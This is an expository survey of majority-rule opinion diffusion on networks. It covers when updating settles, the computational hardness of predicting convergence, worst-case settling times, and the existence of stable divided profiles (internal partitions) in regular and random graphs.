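In *Stability in Binary Opinion Diffusion* (2017), Christoff and Grossi replace such partial results with an exact condition. It covers majority rule and every other rule under which extra support for a preference never makes an agent abandon it. They describe each agent's rule by its winning coalitions, groups that can make the agent declare 1 by all declaring 1, and its veto coalitions, groups that can make it declare 0 by all declaring 0. Under majority rule, if an agent has three influencers, any two of them form both a winning and a veto coalition. If it has four, either kind of coalition needs three of them, or two plus the agent itself, because the agent keeps its current opinion in a tie.

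An agent declares 1 in the next round exactly when the agents now declaring 1 include a winning coalition for it. In a stable profile, the agents declaring 1 include a winning coalition for each of their members, and the agents declaring 0 include a veto coalition for each of theirs. According to Grandi's summary of the theorem, diffusion from a given profile settles if and only if the coalitions, the profile and the network satisfy a certain condition.

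### Why there is no quick test

An exact condition is useful in practice only if checking it is easier than running the process. Chistikov and colleagues proved that no exact condition for one-way networks is easy to check in general, unless a basic and widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

Their result concerns the class PSPACE, which contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, all of which are in PSPACE because a computer can't fill more memory than it has time to write. Most researchers believe that PSPACE also contains problems outside P. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one such problem would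 therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in PSPACE.

Chistikov and colleagues prove that two problems about simultaneous majority updating are PSPACE-complete:

- *Convergence*: given a directed network and a starting profile, does the process reach a stable profile?
- *Convergence guarantee*: given only a directed network, is there a starting profile from which the process never reaches a stable profile?

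It is easy to show that both problems are in PSPACE, because a computer can run the process while storing only the current profile and a counter of rounds. If the process hasn't settled after 2ⁿ rounds, it has repeated an unstable profile and will never settle. For the second problem, the computer tries each starting profile in turn, reusing the same memory.

The hard part is building, for any computation with limited memory, a network that settles if and only if the computation halts. Majority rule seems badly suited to this. It treats 0 and 1 alike, so neither preference naturally means "true". An agent also can't adopt the opposite of what most of its influencers prefer, so it can't express "not".

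Chistikov and colleagues avoid both problems by representing each bit with a pair of agents. A pair declaring 1, 0 means true, and a pair declaring 0, 1 means false. To negate a bit, each agent in a new pair copies the opposite member of the old pair. To compute "and", the network uses a reference pair that always declares 1, 0. The first agent of the output pair follows the first agents of the two input pairs and the reference agent at 0, so it declares 1 only if both inputs are true. The second output agent follows the second agents of the input pairs and the reference agent at 1, so it declares 1 if either input is false.

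These parts are enough to build any logical circuit, including one that computes the next state of a computer's memory from its current state. Connecting the circuit's outputs back to its inputs makes the network carry out one step after another. The circuit needs one-way influence so that later layers do not disturb earlier ones.

The network also has to settle if the computation halts. Chistikov and colleagues therefore add an alarm, made up of four agents who all influence one another and start evenly split. They switch in every round but stay evenly split, so their votes cancel out for everyone they influence. When the computation halts, the circuit produces a pair whose two agents agree, which represents neither true nor false. A line of further pairs passes this agreement along until it reaches the alarm and upsets the even split. All four alarm agents then declare the same preference.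 According to the proof in a longer 2019 version of the paper, they outvote the other influencers of every agent in the circuit, since each agent has at most three. The whole network becomes unanimous within six rounds of the agreement reaching the end of the line. If the computation never halts, the alarm agents keep switching and the network never settles.

The alarm also makes the second problem hard. In that problem, the starting profile can be anything, including one that represents no computation. But any pair that agrees when it shouldn't sets off the alarm, and the network settles. The network can therefore keep changing forever only if its starting profile represents a computation that never halts.

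Christoff and Grossi's theorem still holds, but this result means that no method can check their condition, or any other exact condition, in polynomial time on every directed network, unless P equals PSPACE. Allowing weighted influence or individual thresholds does not make the problem easier, because majority rule is a special case of both. Quick tests remain possible for particular kinds of network, such as those without loops, or if the test may sometimes fail to give an answer. The proof concerns the worst case, and Chistikov and colleagues leave open how hard the problem is on random networks.

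Outcomes are much easier to predict on two-way networks, because M limits how long the process can run before it repeats itself. A computer can run the process and see whether it ends in a stable profile or a cycle of two. These networks can still compute, and Maldonado and colleagues cite a proof that predicting the outcome is P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in P, even when every agent has exactly three neighbours. But every change from two rounds earlier uses up some of M, so the network can't compute indefinitely.

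Two-way links give this protection only for some schedules. If fixed groups of agents take turns, with everyone in a group updating together, two-way networks can be as hard to predict as one-way ones. Chistikov and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Goles and others that prediction in this case is PSPACE-hard. Such a schedule lies between updating one at a time and updating all at once, but it allows far more complicated behaviour than either.

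## How long it takes to settle

The proofs that updating settles also give an upper limit on how long it can take. One-at-a-time updating makes at most as many switches as there are links, and M gives a similar limit on the number of simultaneous rounds. Since n agents can have up to n(n − 1)/2 links, both limits can grow in proportion to n².

Frischknecht and colleagues proved that some networks take nearly n² rounds to settle under simultaneous updating. According to them, most people who had worked on the problem believed that the worst case was only on the order of n rounds.

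### The slowest order of single switches

A long run has to use up the disagreement count as slowly as possible. Frischknecht and colleagues designed a network and an order in which every switch lowers the count by exactly one. They number the agents from 0 and start the even-numbered agents on one preference and the odd-numbered agents on the other. The first third of the agents all have links to one another, and their remaining links leave agent 0 with one more neighbour against it than for it. The agents then switch in phases:

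0; then 1, 0; then 2, 0, 1; then 3, 1, 0, 2; and so on.

Each phase brings in one new agent, which switches first, and the earlier agents then switch in the reverse of their previous order. All the earlier agents agree with the new agent at the start of the phase, so when it switches, the last agent to have moved loses an agreeing neighbour. That agent was content by a margin of only one, so it switches too. This causes the agent that moved before it to switch, and so on back through the group.

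With n/3 phases, this gives about n²/18 switches. A hundred agents can make roughly 550 switches, compared with the earlier upper limit of 2,500. The two bounds differ by a constant factor, so the worst case is on the order of n².

On every network and from every start, some order avoids this back and forth and finishes within 2n switches. No order can do much better in general. If 100 agents are all linked to one another and 49 of them declare 0, those 49 must switch one by one, whatever the order.

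### Running a row back and forth

When everyone updates at once, even a row of agents can be slow to settle. Suppose the preferences alternate along the row, except that the last two agents agree. Those two keep their preference, and it spreads along the row by one agent per round, so a row of 100 agents takes 98 rounds to settle. Kaaser and colleagues prove that no network takes more rounds than one plus the number of links, minus half the number of agents who have an odd number of neighbours. For the row of 100, this limit is 99.

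A row has about as many links as agents. To take many more rounds to settle than it has agents, a network needs many more links, and the same agents must switch repeatedly. Frischknecht and colleagues achieve this with a gadget that resets a row each time it finishes changing.

The gadget is called a transistor. It has three base agents, *k* collectors and *k* emitters, with every collector linked to every emitter. When a signal reaches the base agents, they switch first, then the collectors, then the emitters, all within four rounds. Each emitter has *k* collectors as neighbours, so it can also have *k* − 1 neighbours outside the transistor without having to follow them. Together, the emitters can influence up to *k*² − *k* outside agents. With *k* = 10, a transistor of 23 agents can control a row of 90.

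The first agent in the row is linked to two emitters, the last to none, and each of the others to one. Suppose the row is at 0 and the emitters are at 1. The first agent has two neighbors at 1 and one at 0, so it switches. The second agent then has two neighbors at 1, the first agent and its own emitter, so it switches in the next round, and the change travels down the row one agent at a time. If the emitters were at 0 and the row at 1, the row would change back in the same order.

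In the simplest version, each transistor switches only once, so the network needs *k* of them to run the row *k* times. Their starting preferences differ so that all but one of their votes cancel out. Each time another transistor switches, it reverses this one-vote majority and starts another run.

The end of the row must trigger the next transistor. Under majority rule, a row that has just changed to 1 can only push a transistor towards 1, but the next run requires a transistor to change to 0. Frischknecht and colleagues solve this by adding a second copy of the network with all preferences reversed, so that the end of each row triggers the transistors in the other copy.

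The rows contain on the order of *k*² agents, and so do the transistors, because there are *k* transistors with 2*k* + 3 agents each. The row runs *k* times and each run takes about *k*² rounds, so the total is about *k*³ rounds, or on the order of *n*^(3/2), where *n* is the number of agents. Frischknecht and colleagues then use the same technique to rerun the whole network, which raises the time to *n*^(7/4). Further repetitions bring the exponent closer to 2.

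For the final construction, their abstract gives a worst case of at least n²/log² n, up to a constant factor, while their theorem gives n²/(log log n)². The theorem's bound is higher and implies the abstract's, so the two do not conflict. The theorem's bound also matches the construction. Each repetition halves the distance between the exponent and 2, so about log log n repetitions reduce the remaining loss from the exponent to a constant factor, and the theorem divides by the square of that number of repetitions. *Convergence Properties of Dynamic Processes on Graphs* (2024) describes the result as tight up to a sub-logarithmic factor, which fits only the theorem. For a million agents, with logarithms to base 2, the abstract divides n² by about 400 and the theorem by about 19.

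Frischknecht and colleagues also simulated the construction. A network of 494 agents took 310 rounds, one of 1,614 took 3,331, and one of 5,518 took 45,985. The largest network had about 11 times as many agents as the smallest and took about 148 times as many rounds. Growth proportional to n² would have made it about 125 times as many, so the results fit the theorem much better than they fit the old belief. However, the construction takes longer to settle than a simple row of agents only when the network is large. A row of 494 agents would have taken 492 rounds, compared with 310 for the network with transistors.

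### Agents with the same neighbours

A network with many links can still settle or start to alternate quickly. If everyone is linked to everyone else, simultaneous updating does so after one round. Kaaser and colleagues explain such cases by grouping agents who have the same neighbours, not counting links within the group.

Agents in a group respond to the same neighbours, so if two of them declare the same preference in some round, they will do so in every later round. Each group therefore shows at most two patterns of behaviour, and two agents can represent it. One agent is enough if the members have no links to one another and each has an odd number of neighbours, because they then all agree after the first round. Kaaser and colleagues prove that the limit on settling time for the resulting smaller network also holds for the original one. Computing this limit takes time proportional to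 the number of links.

On a star with a thousand leaves, the general limit is 501 rounds. All the leaves have the same single neighbour, so the star shrinks to two agents and one link, and the limit falls to at most two rounds. The reduction can be much larger. Suppose 1,000 agents form four teams of 250, and each agent is linked to everyone outside its own team. The network has 375,000 links, but keeping only two representatives per team leaves 24, so the network settles in at most 25 rounds.

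The method helps less when few agents have exactly the same neighbours, because almost every group then consists of one agent and the network hardly shrinks.

### Why the slowest start is hard to find

Kaaser and colleagues proved that finding the exact longest possible settling time, rather than an upper limit on it, is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has some evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. As with PSPACE-complete problems, a polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would give such a method for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that none exists. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is NP-complete.

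The problem is to decide whether a given network has a starting profile from which simultaneous updating takes at least a given number of rounds. It is in NP because anyone shown such a profile can run the process and count the rounds. Kaaser and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard by translating 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into it. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

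The network has two large groups for each variable, one for x and one for "not x", and the members of each group are all linked to one another. Each clause has one agent, which is linked to two members of each of the three groups in its clause and to four agents that stay at 1. If any of the three groups is at 1, at least six of the clause agent's eleven neighbours are at 1, so it declares 1. Otherwise at most five are, and it declares 0. A further agent changes to 1 only when all the clause agents are at 1. That change starts a chain reaction along a row with four agents per variable, which also checks that x and "not x" have opposite values.

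If some assignment of truth values makes the formula true, the change spreads down the entire row from the matching starting profile. With 100 variables, this takes 404 rounds. If no assignment does, the network settles sooner from every starting profile. A fast algorithm for finding the longest settling time would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

This difficulty comes from searching through 2ⁿ possible starts, since running the process from one start is easy on a two-way network. On one-way networks, Chistikov and colleagues found that it is hard to predict what happens even from a known start.

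### Weighted links

The limit of n² depends on all links counting equally. Kaaser and colleagues credit Keller, Peleg and Wattenhofer with extending the transistor construction to weighted links in 2014. *Stabilization Time in Minority Processes* (2019) reports that the worst-case settling time with weighted links is exponential in n. This happens even though each link has the same weight in both directions.

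Small whole-number weights rule out such long runs. If the weights are whole numbers, each switch lowers the total weight of disagreeing links by at least one, so the number of switches cannot exceed the total weight of all links. With weights from 1 to 10, this limit is at most ten times the number of links. A run with whole-number weights can be exponentially long only if their total is exponentially large.

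### Switching only under a larger majority

People may change their minds only when more than a bare majority disagrees with them. Papp and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A General Stabilization Bound for Influence Propagation in Graphs*, consider agents who switch only if at least a share (1 + λ)/2 of their neighbours disagree with them, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.4, an agent switches only if at least 70% of its neighbours disagree. They assume that agents update one at a time, and they consider the worst possible network, starting opinions and update order.

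Each switch by an agent with *d* neighbours now lowers the disagreement count by at least λ*d*. An agent starts with at most *d* disagreeing links, so if its switches could remove only those initial disagreements, it would switch at most 1/λ times, and the total number of switches would be on the order of n. A process can last longer only if disagreements move from agents with many neighbours to agents with few, whose switches each lower the count by less.

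Papp and Wattenhofer arrange the agents in levels. Each agent receives disagreements from a share 1 − φ of its neighbours on the level before and passes them on to the remaining share φ on the level after. From one level to the next, the number of neighbours per agent falls by a factor of (1 − φ)/φ, while the number of switches per agent grows by a factor of (1 − φ)/(λ + φ). A small φ makes the number of neighbours fall quickly, so there are few levels and few chances for the switches to multiply. A large φ gives more levels but less growth at each. The best compromise is the φ between 0 and (1 − λ)/2 that maximises

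log((1 − φ)/(λ + φ)) / log((1 − φ)/φ).

They call this maximum f(λ) and prove that the worst case takes about n^(1 + f(λ)) switches, up to an arbitrarily small error in the exponent. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the exponent falls from 2 to 1, so even a modest reluctance to switch rules out the slowest runs, which take about n^2 switches. The exponent is about 1.51 if agents need 60% of their neighbours against them before they switch, 1.27 if they need 70%, and 1.05 if they need 90%.

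### A random start with the worst order

All the constructions so far use a carefully chosen starting profile, but long runs can also follow a random start. In *Stabilization Bounds for Influence Propagation from a Random Initial State*, Papp and Wattenhofer (2021) set each agent's starting preference by a fair coin toss, but still allow the worst network and the worst order of single switches. They prove that under simple majority rule, some networks then take on the order of n² switches, with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows.

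The main part of the network is a large group whose members all have the same neighbours. These neighbours are split almost evenly between 0 and 1. Half of them are in a set A, whose members want to declare 1, and half are in a set B, whose members want to declare 0. When one member of A switches to 1, the whole group tips to 1, and when one member of B then switches to 0, the group tips back. Alternating between A and B makes the group switch again and again.

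For this to work, A and B need outside neighbours that pull them in opposite directions. A random start does not supply these, so Papp and Wattenhofer add further groups. By chance, some of these start with slightly more 1s than 0s and others with slightly more 0s. Whoever chooses the order can turn the random start into a bad one by using these small majorities to make larger groups agree, until A and B each have the neighbours they need.

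With a higher threshold, where agents switch only if more than three quarters of their neighbours disagree with them, every network settles within order n log n switches with high probability. This is because an agent with many neighbours starts out disagreeing with about half of them. Suppose we count all disagreements except those between two such agents that have lasted from the start. To go from about a half to more than three quarters, an agent must have counted disagreements with more than a quarter of its neighbours. After it switches, it disagrees with fewer than a quarter. Each switch therefore lowers the count, which is at most about n log n at the start.

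For thresholds below two thirds, Papp and Wattenhofer can still build networks that take on the order of n^(1 + c) switches to settle, where c is positive and depends on the threshold. They leave open what happens between two thirds and three quarters.

### Tossing a coin at a tie

Breaking ties by coin toss can slow the process far more than any change in the threshold. Zehmakan proved that, with this rule, simultaneous updating can take an exponential number of rounds on average to settle, even with unweighted links. Settling here means reaching a set of profiles that the process can never leave.

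The proof uses two stars, the larger one all at 0 and the smaller one all at 1. About a third of the agents are outside both stars, and each is connected only to the two centres. These middle agents always see one 0 and one 1, so they toss a coin in every round. The centre of the smaller star has one more neighbour among the middle agents than among its own leaves, so it stays at 1 unless every middle agent picks 0 in the same round.

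With 93 agents, there are 30 middle agents, and the chance of this happening in any one round is 1 in 2³⁰. The process cannot settle until it happens, which takes more than a billion rounds on average. If tied agents kept their preferences instead, the same starting profile would be stable and nobody would ever switch.

The effect is milder on some networks. On a ring with two-way links, simultaneous updating takes at most about n/2 rounds if tied agents keep their preferences, and on the order of n² rounds if they toss coins.

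### From worst cases to ordinary networks

The table lists the bounds with their assumptions. Links are two-way and, except in the fifth row, unweighted.

| Updating rule | Assumptions | Longest settling time |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Worst network, start and order | Order n² switches |
| One at a time | Worst network and start, best order | Order n switches |
| All at once | Worst network and start | At least order n²/(log log n)² and at most order n² rounds |
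| All at once | Given network, worst start | At most 1 + the number of links left after merging agents with the same neighbours |
| Weighted links | Worst network, weights and start | Exponential in n |
| One at a time, with a share (1 + λ)/2 needed to switch | Worst network, start and order | About n^(1 + f(λ)) switches |
| One at a time | Random start, worst network and order | Order n² switches, with high probability |
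| One at a time, with a threshold below 2/3 | Random start, worst network and order | At least order n^(1 + c) switches, with high probability |
| One at a time, with a threshold above 3/4 | Random start, worst network and order | At most order n log n switches, with high probability |
| All at once, coin tosses at ties | Worst network and start | Exponential in n, on average |

The upper limits hold for all networks, including friendship networks. The slow examples show that nobody can improve these limits much without assuming more about the network, the start or the order, but they are not evidence that real groups take anywhere near that long. In the n² example for single switches, every agent has to move exactly when its neighbours are against it by one, and nobody arranges the decisions of a real group this way. The upper limits for the worst order also hold for a random order, but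 the table has no separate bound for how long a random order usually takes.

On a ring, a typical start settles much faster than the worst one. If agents keep their preferences when tied, a ring of 1,000 agents can take 499 simultaneous rounds to settle, but only if the preferences alternate almost all the way round. Preferences set by coin tosses rarely alternate for long. Out and Zehmakan (2021) prove in *Majority Vote in Social Networks* that the average time from a random start on a ring is at most log n, which is about ten rounds for 1,000 agents.

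They also ran simultaneous updating from random starts on data from Facebook, Twitter, Slashdot and YouTube. The process took longest when the two preferences were equally likely at the start. The YouTube network has about 1.1 million users and 3 million links, so the general limit would allow roughly 3 million rounds. Their results support a settling time that grows no faster than some power of log n, which is about 20 for that network before raising it to the power. Researchers widely believe that such a bound holds for every network, but they have proved it only for special classes. The bound would not contradict the order n² result for random starts, because that result lets someone choose the update order after seeing the starting preferences, and simultaneous updating leaves no order to choose.

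The experiments have limits too. Out and Zehmakan treated one-way links, such as following someone on Twitter, as two-way, and they averaged over eight runs. They also assigned each user's starting preference independently, whereas real friends often agree before either influences the other.

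## Which profiles are stable

Updating one at a time always ends in a stable profile, but the proof does not show which one. Both unanimous profiles are stable on every network, so disagreement can last only if some divided profile, with both preferences present, is also stable.

A divided profile splits the agents into two camps. It is stable exactly when the split is an internal partition, meaning that everyone has at least half of their neighbours in their own camp. Equivalently, as we saw, no single switch lowers the disagreement count, which is the number of links between the camps. In their 2010 survey, *Satisfactory graph partition, variants, and generalizations*, Bazgan, Tuza and Vanderpooten credit this version to Shafique and Dutton.

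If a network can be cut in two by removing fewer links than the least-connected agent has neighbours, the cut that removes the fewest links gives a stable split. Neither side is a single agent, because isolating an agent means removing all of its links. If any one agent changes sides, both sides still have members, so the number of cross links cannot fall below the minimum. Two communities meet this condition if everyone in them has more neighbours than there are links between the communities.

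### Small networks

A network of two triangles joined by one link has stable profiles in which the agents are divided. If one triangle declares 0 and the other declares 1, the two agents at the ends of the joining link each agree with two of their three neighbours, and the other four agents agree with both of theirs. No stable profile divides a triangle, because the odd one out would disagree with both other members and have at most one other neighbour to agree with. So only four of the 64 possible profiles are stable, the two unanimous ones and the two in which the triangles declare opposite values.

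A ring of six agents has many more stable profiles. A profile is stable exactly when every agent agrees with at least one of its two neighbours. Besides the two unanimous profiles, the stable ones have one block of 0s and one block of 1s, each with at least two agents. There can't be more blocks, because four blocks of two would need eight agents. There are 15 ways to choose which two of the six links between neighbours separate the blocks. Six of them leave an agent alone in its block, and each of the other nine gives two profiles, depending on which block declares 1. The ring therefore has 2 + 18 = 20 stable profiles.

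When everyone is linked to everyone else, only unanimity is stable. If the smaller camp has *k* members, each of them agrees with *k* − 1 others and disagrees with at least *k*.

Suppose a network consists of two teams, and each person is linked to everyone on the other team but no one on their own. The stable profiles depend on whether the team sizes are odd or even. If one team has an odd number of members, everyone on the other team sees the same majority and must follow it. The other team is then unanimous, so the first team must match it. If both teams have an even number of members, a profile in which half of each team declares 0 and the other half declares 1 is also stable, because everyone sees a tie.

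### Cohesive sets

A cohesive set is a non-empty group whose members each have at least half of their neighbours inside the group. A network has a divided stable profile exactly when it contains two cohesive sets with no members in common, so we can often show that such a profile exists without working out everyone's opinion in it.

The two camps of a divided stable profile are cohesive, so a network with such a profile has two disjoint cohesive sets. Conversely, suppose a network has two disjoint cohesive sets, A and B. Everyone in A starts at 1, everyone in B starts at 0, and the remaining agents start at either value. Agents then update one at a time. No member of A can be the first in A to switch to 0, because at least half of its neighbours are in A and still declare 1. The same argument applies to B. We know that the process stops, so it reaches a stable profile in which A still declares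 1 and B still declares 0.

Bazgan, Tuza and Vanderpooten build the profile directly in *The satisfactory partition problem*. A simplified version of their method adds to A any agent outside both sets that has at least half of its neighbours in A, then repeats this with the enlarged A until no such agent remains. Each remaining agent has more than half of its neighbours outside A, so all of them can join B.

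The test is especially easy to use when no agent has more than four neighbours. Any closed loop of linked agents is then a cohesive set, because each member has two neighbours on the loop. If the network contains two loops that share no agents, it has a divided stable profile, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

### Cohesive groups and contagion

Ban and Linial (2013), in *Internal Partitions of Regular Graphs*, came to this subject by asking whether a society can keep both PC and Mac users if everyone adopts the choice of most of their neighbours. They also consider the case where one choice is more persuasive, citing the economist Stephen Morris. His *Contagion* (2000) studies splits where each member of one group has at least a share *q* of their neighbours in that group, and each member of the other has at least a share 1 − *q* in theirs. Majority dynamics is the case *q* =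 ½.

In coordination games where agreeing on one option gives a higher payoff than agreeing on the other, an agent prefers 1 when more than a share *q* ≠ 1/2 of its neighbours declare 1. If every member of a group declares 0 and has at least a share 1 − *q* of its neighbours inside the group, no member will ever switch to 1, whatever agents outside the group declare.

Cohesive groups are also the only obstacle to 1 spreading to everyone. Suppose some agents start at 1 and never go back, and the others switch to 1 whenever they prefer it. If the spread stops before reaching everyone, each agent left at 0 has at most a share *q* of its neighbours at 1. At least a share 1 − *q* of its neighbours are then also at 0, so the agents left at 0 form a cohesive group in Morris's sense.

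On the ring of six, two neighbouring agents at 1 can cause the whole ring to switch to 1 if *q* is a quarter. Each agent next to them has one of its two neighbours at 1, which is more than a quarter, so it switches. To stay at 0, a group would need three quarters of each member's neighbours inside it. On a ring that means both neighbours, so only the whole ring qualifies. Under majority rule one neighbour is enough, so any two adjacent agents at 0 can stay there.

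### A theorem that falls one link short

A 1996 theorem by Michael Stiebitz comes close to guaranteeing a divided stable profile on every network. Suppose each agent needs at least *a* neighbours in its own group if it is in the first group and at least *b* if it is in the second, where *a* and *b* may differ from agent to agent. Stiebitz proved that the agents can be split into two non-empty groups that meet these requirements whenever every agent has at least *a* + *b* + 1 neighbours.

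An agent with six neighbours is stable only if at least three of them are in its own camp, whichever camp it joins. The theorem would require 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 neighbours, one more than the agent has. An agent with five neighbours also needs three in its own camp, so it is two short of the required seven. The extra link, the + 1 in this sum, cannot simply be dropped, because complete networks have no divided stable profile.

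The theorem guarantees that every network in which each agent has at least three neighbours can be split into two camps so that nobody is more than one neighbour short of what stability requires. If each agent has six neighbours, for example, the split can give everyone in one camp at least three neighbours in their own camp, and everyone in the other at least two.

Networks without short loops need less. Atsushi Kaneko proved in 1998 that *a* + *b* neighbours are enough if the network has no triangles and *a* and *b* are at least 1. A triangle-free network in which everyone has an even, non-zero number of neighbours therefore always has a divided stable profile. Ruling out loops of four as well saves another link and covers odd numbers. *Majority C-coloring of graphs* (2026) lists the resulting condition: if the shortest loop has at least five agents, the only networks without a divided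 stable profile are stars. (Networks with no loops at all count as meeting the condition.)

Friendship networks contain many triangles, so these conditions seldom apply to them. But triangles often help make a group cohesive. A network is difficult when every cohesive set is so large, or has so many ties to the rest of the network, that the remaining members cannot form a second one.

### Regular networks

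A network is regular if everyone has the same number of neighbours, called its degree. Matt DeVos asked in 2009 whether, for each fixed degree, all but finitely many regular networks have a divided stable profile. Complete networks and stars are obvious exceptions, but they don't answer his question, because only one complete network has any given degree and stars with two or more leaves aren't regular.

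Every network in which each agent has three neighbours has an internal partition, except for two networks: four agents all linked to one another, and two teams of three in which each agent is linked to everyone on the other team. The proof starts with the shortest closed loop in the network. Each agent on the loop has two of its three neighbours there. If the loop has at least five agents, no agent outside it can have two neighbours on it, because that would create a shorter loop. Each outside agent therefore has at least two of its three neighbours outside, so the loop and the rest of the network form an internal partition. Loops of three or four agents require a check of individual cases.

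For degree 4, Bazgan and colleagues start from the fact that a network with more than eight agents has a loop containing fewer than half of them. Each loop member has at most two neighbours outside the loop. After we remove the loop, the remaining agents still have more than two neighbours each on average, so there must be another loop among them. The two loops are separate cohesive sets. Checking the few small networks directly shows that the only exception is the complete network of five. Shafique and Dutton had already settled degrees 3 and 4, but did not address how to find the partitions efficiently.

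They also conjectured that complete networks are the only exceptions for even degrees. Ban and Linial disproved this with a network of three teams of three, in which each agent is linked to the six agents outside its own team. In a stable split into two camps, each agent needs at least three allies from other teams. The smaller camp has at most four members, so it would need exactly four, all from different teams. This is impossible with only three teams, so no split is stable.

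Ban and Linial nevertheless proved that degree 6 has finitely many exceptions. They start with a bisection (a split into halves whose sizes differ by at most one) that has the fewest possible cross links. If both halves contained an unhappy agent, each with at most two of its six neighbours on its own side, exchanging the two would remove at least two cross links, which is impossible because the bisection already has the fewest. So at least one half is a cohesive set. Counting cross links then shows that a large enough network must have an internal partition. Their 2013 version covers networks of 14 or more agents, and later papers give the final threshold as 12, the lowest possible.

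### Degrees 5 and 8

A bisection with few cross links can guarantee that a divided stable profile exists, even if the bisection itself is not stable. For degree 5, *A note on internal partitions* (Bärnkopf, Nagy and Paulovics, 2021) proves this for bisections with at most *n*/2 + 5 cross links. The two halves start in opposite camps, and unhappy agents switch one at a time. Because each agent has five neighbours, each switch removes at least one cross link. Before a camp can disappear, it must shrink to two members, which takes at least *n*/2 − 2 switches and leaves at most seven cross links. But two agents with five neighbours each have at least eight links to the other camp, so the process must stop while both camps still have members.

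At that time, the best general result for random networks of degree 5 gave a bisection with about 0.5028*n* cross links, just over the limit. Csóka, Fekete and colleagues (2025), in *Bisection width, max-cut and internal partitions of 5-regular graphs*, lowered this to 0.4965*n* by adding a step to an existing method. After the existing method splits the agents into two halves, the new step swaps some of the agents who have most of their neighbours in the other half. It follows that almost every network of degree 5 has a divided stable profile, meaning that the share of networks with such a profile tends to 1 as *n* grows.

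This approach stops working at degree 7, where the corresponding limit is *n*/2 + 11. A lower bound by Béla Bollobás, which Bazgan and colleagues quote in their survey, implies that almost every such network has at least 0.64*n* cross links in every bisection.

In October 2026, Lin and Zeng proved in *Internal partitions of 5-regular and 8-regular graphs* that every network of degree 5 or 8 with at least ten million agents, not just almost every one, has a divided stable profile. Their proof also starts with the bisection that has the fewest cross links, but it shows that each half contains a cohesive set.

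For degree 5, call the halves A and B and suppose that B contains no cohesive set. Then some member of B has at most two of its five neighbours in B. Moving this agent to A reduces the number of cross links by at least one. What remains of B still has no cohesive set, so we can repeat the move. After *t* moves, the number of cross links has fallen by at least *t*. We can make the halves equal again by moving any *t* agents from the enlarged A to B. Since the original bisection had the fewest cross links, this must raise the number by at least *t*, whichever agents we choose.

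That puts a strict limit on how closely linked the agents in A can be. Most of them have four neighbours on their own side and one on the other, so sending one of them across adds three cross links. If two of them are linked and move together, the link between them does not become a cross link, which saves two compared with counting them separately. A group of *t* such agents with *m* links among them therefore adds 3*t* − 2*m* cross links. This must be at least *t*, so *m* can be at most *t*. (The argument sets aside agents who are linked to those already moved from B.)

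So no small group of these agents can have more links than members. But Lin and Zeng show that the agents as a whole have many more links than members, and that some fairly small group must then have more links than members too. This contradiction means that B contains a cohesive set, and the same argument works for A. The small group can have up to about 24√(*n*/2) agents, so the proof needs a large network.

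The threshold of ten million comes from Lin and Zeng's method, and they do not claim it is the best possible. Ban and Linial's computer experiments suggested that 18 agents are enough for degree 5 and 26 for degree 7. DeVos's question is still open for degree 7 and for every degree of 9 or more. Lin and Zeng's count does not work for degree 7, because it allows agents in A an average of six neighbours on their own side, while the later steps need an average of at most five.

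Almost every regular network of even degree has an internal partition. In *Asymptotically Almost Every 2r-regular Graph has an Internal Partition*, Linial and Louis (2017) adapted Stiebitz's method to show that a network has an internal partition if every agent has an even number of neighbours and no four agents have more than four links among them. As a random regular network grows, the expected number of groups of four with five or six links falls towards zero, so almost every regular network meets the second condition.

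Linial and Louis also searched by computer for internal partitions of random regular networks with 30 to 10,000 agents and degrees from 4 to 50. They moved unhappy agents to the other camp, and whenever one camp became too large, they moved a random member out of it. The search succeeded every time, in fewer than 5*n* steps. This is good evidence that typical regular networks, including those of odd degree, have internal partitions, but random sampling could easily miss a rare exception.

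The known exceptions of even degree are all dense. Ban and Linial conjecture that every exception of even degree *d* has fewer than 2*d* agents, which means each agent is linked to more than half of the network. If they are right, no large regular network of even degree is an exception when each agent is linked to only a small share of the others.

### Equal camps in a random network

In the random graph G(*n*,½), everyone has about *n*/2 neighbours. In 1988 Zoltán Füredi conjectured that this graph almost always has a bisection in which nearly all agents are friendly, meaning they have more neighbours on their own side than on the other. This is harder than finding an internal partition, because moving every agent who isn't friendly to one side could make the sides unequal.

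Ferber, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Friendly bisections of random graphs*, proved the conjecture by repeatedly exchanging large batches of the unfriendliest agents between the two sides. Each exchange substantially lowers the number of cross links, so only a limited number of exchanges are possible. This process could leave one side friendly and the other full of unfriendly agents. Most of the proof shows that the numbers of unfriendly agents on the two sides stay almost equal throughout, so when one side has almost none left, the other does too.

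Their result still allows a small share of unhappy agents, so it does not give a stable profile. Minzer, Sah and Sawhney (2023) removed these exceptions in *On Perfectly Friendly Bisections of Random Graphs*. They proved that, with probability tending to 1, some bisection gives every agent about 0.1757√*n* more neighbours on its own side than on the other, and that no bisection gives everyone a noticeably larger margin. In a network of 10,000 agents, the margin is about 18, or roughly 2,509 neighbours on an agent's own side and 2,491 on the other. The proof relies on a numerical condition that they checked by computer. *Maximally-stable Local Optima in Random Graphs and Spin Glasses* (2023), written at the same time, found a similar sharp limit for the margin that nearly all agents can have.

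There are fewer than 2ⁿ bisections, and in each a typical agent is friendly with probability about 1/2. If agents were independent, we would expect at most about one bisection to make them all friendly. But they are dependent, because having unusually few cross links makes every agent more likely to be friendly. Minzer and colleagues' formula implies that the average number of bisections in which everyone is friendly grows roughly like 1.22ⁿ.

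A few unusual networks could account for a large average, so Minzer and colleagues also estimate the average of the square of this number. This estimate shows that at least some fixed share of networks have such a bisection. They then prove that almost any network can be turned into one that does by changing so few links at each agent that the margins hardly change.

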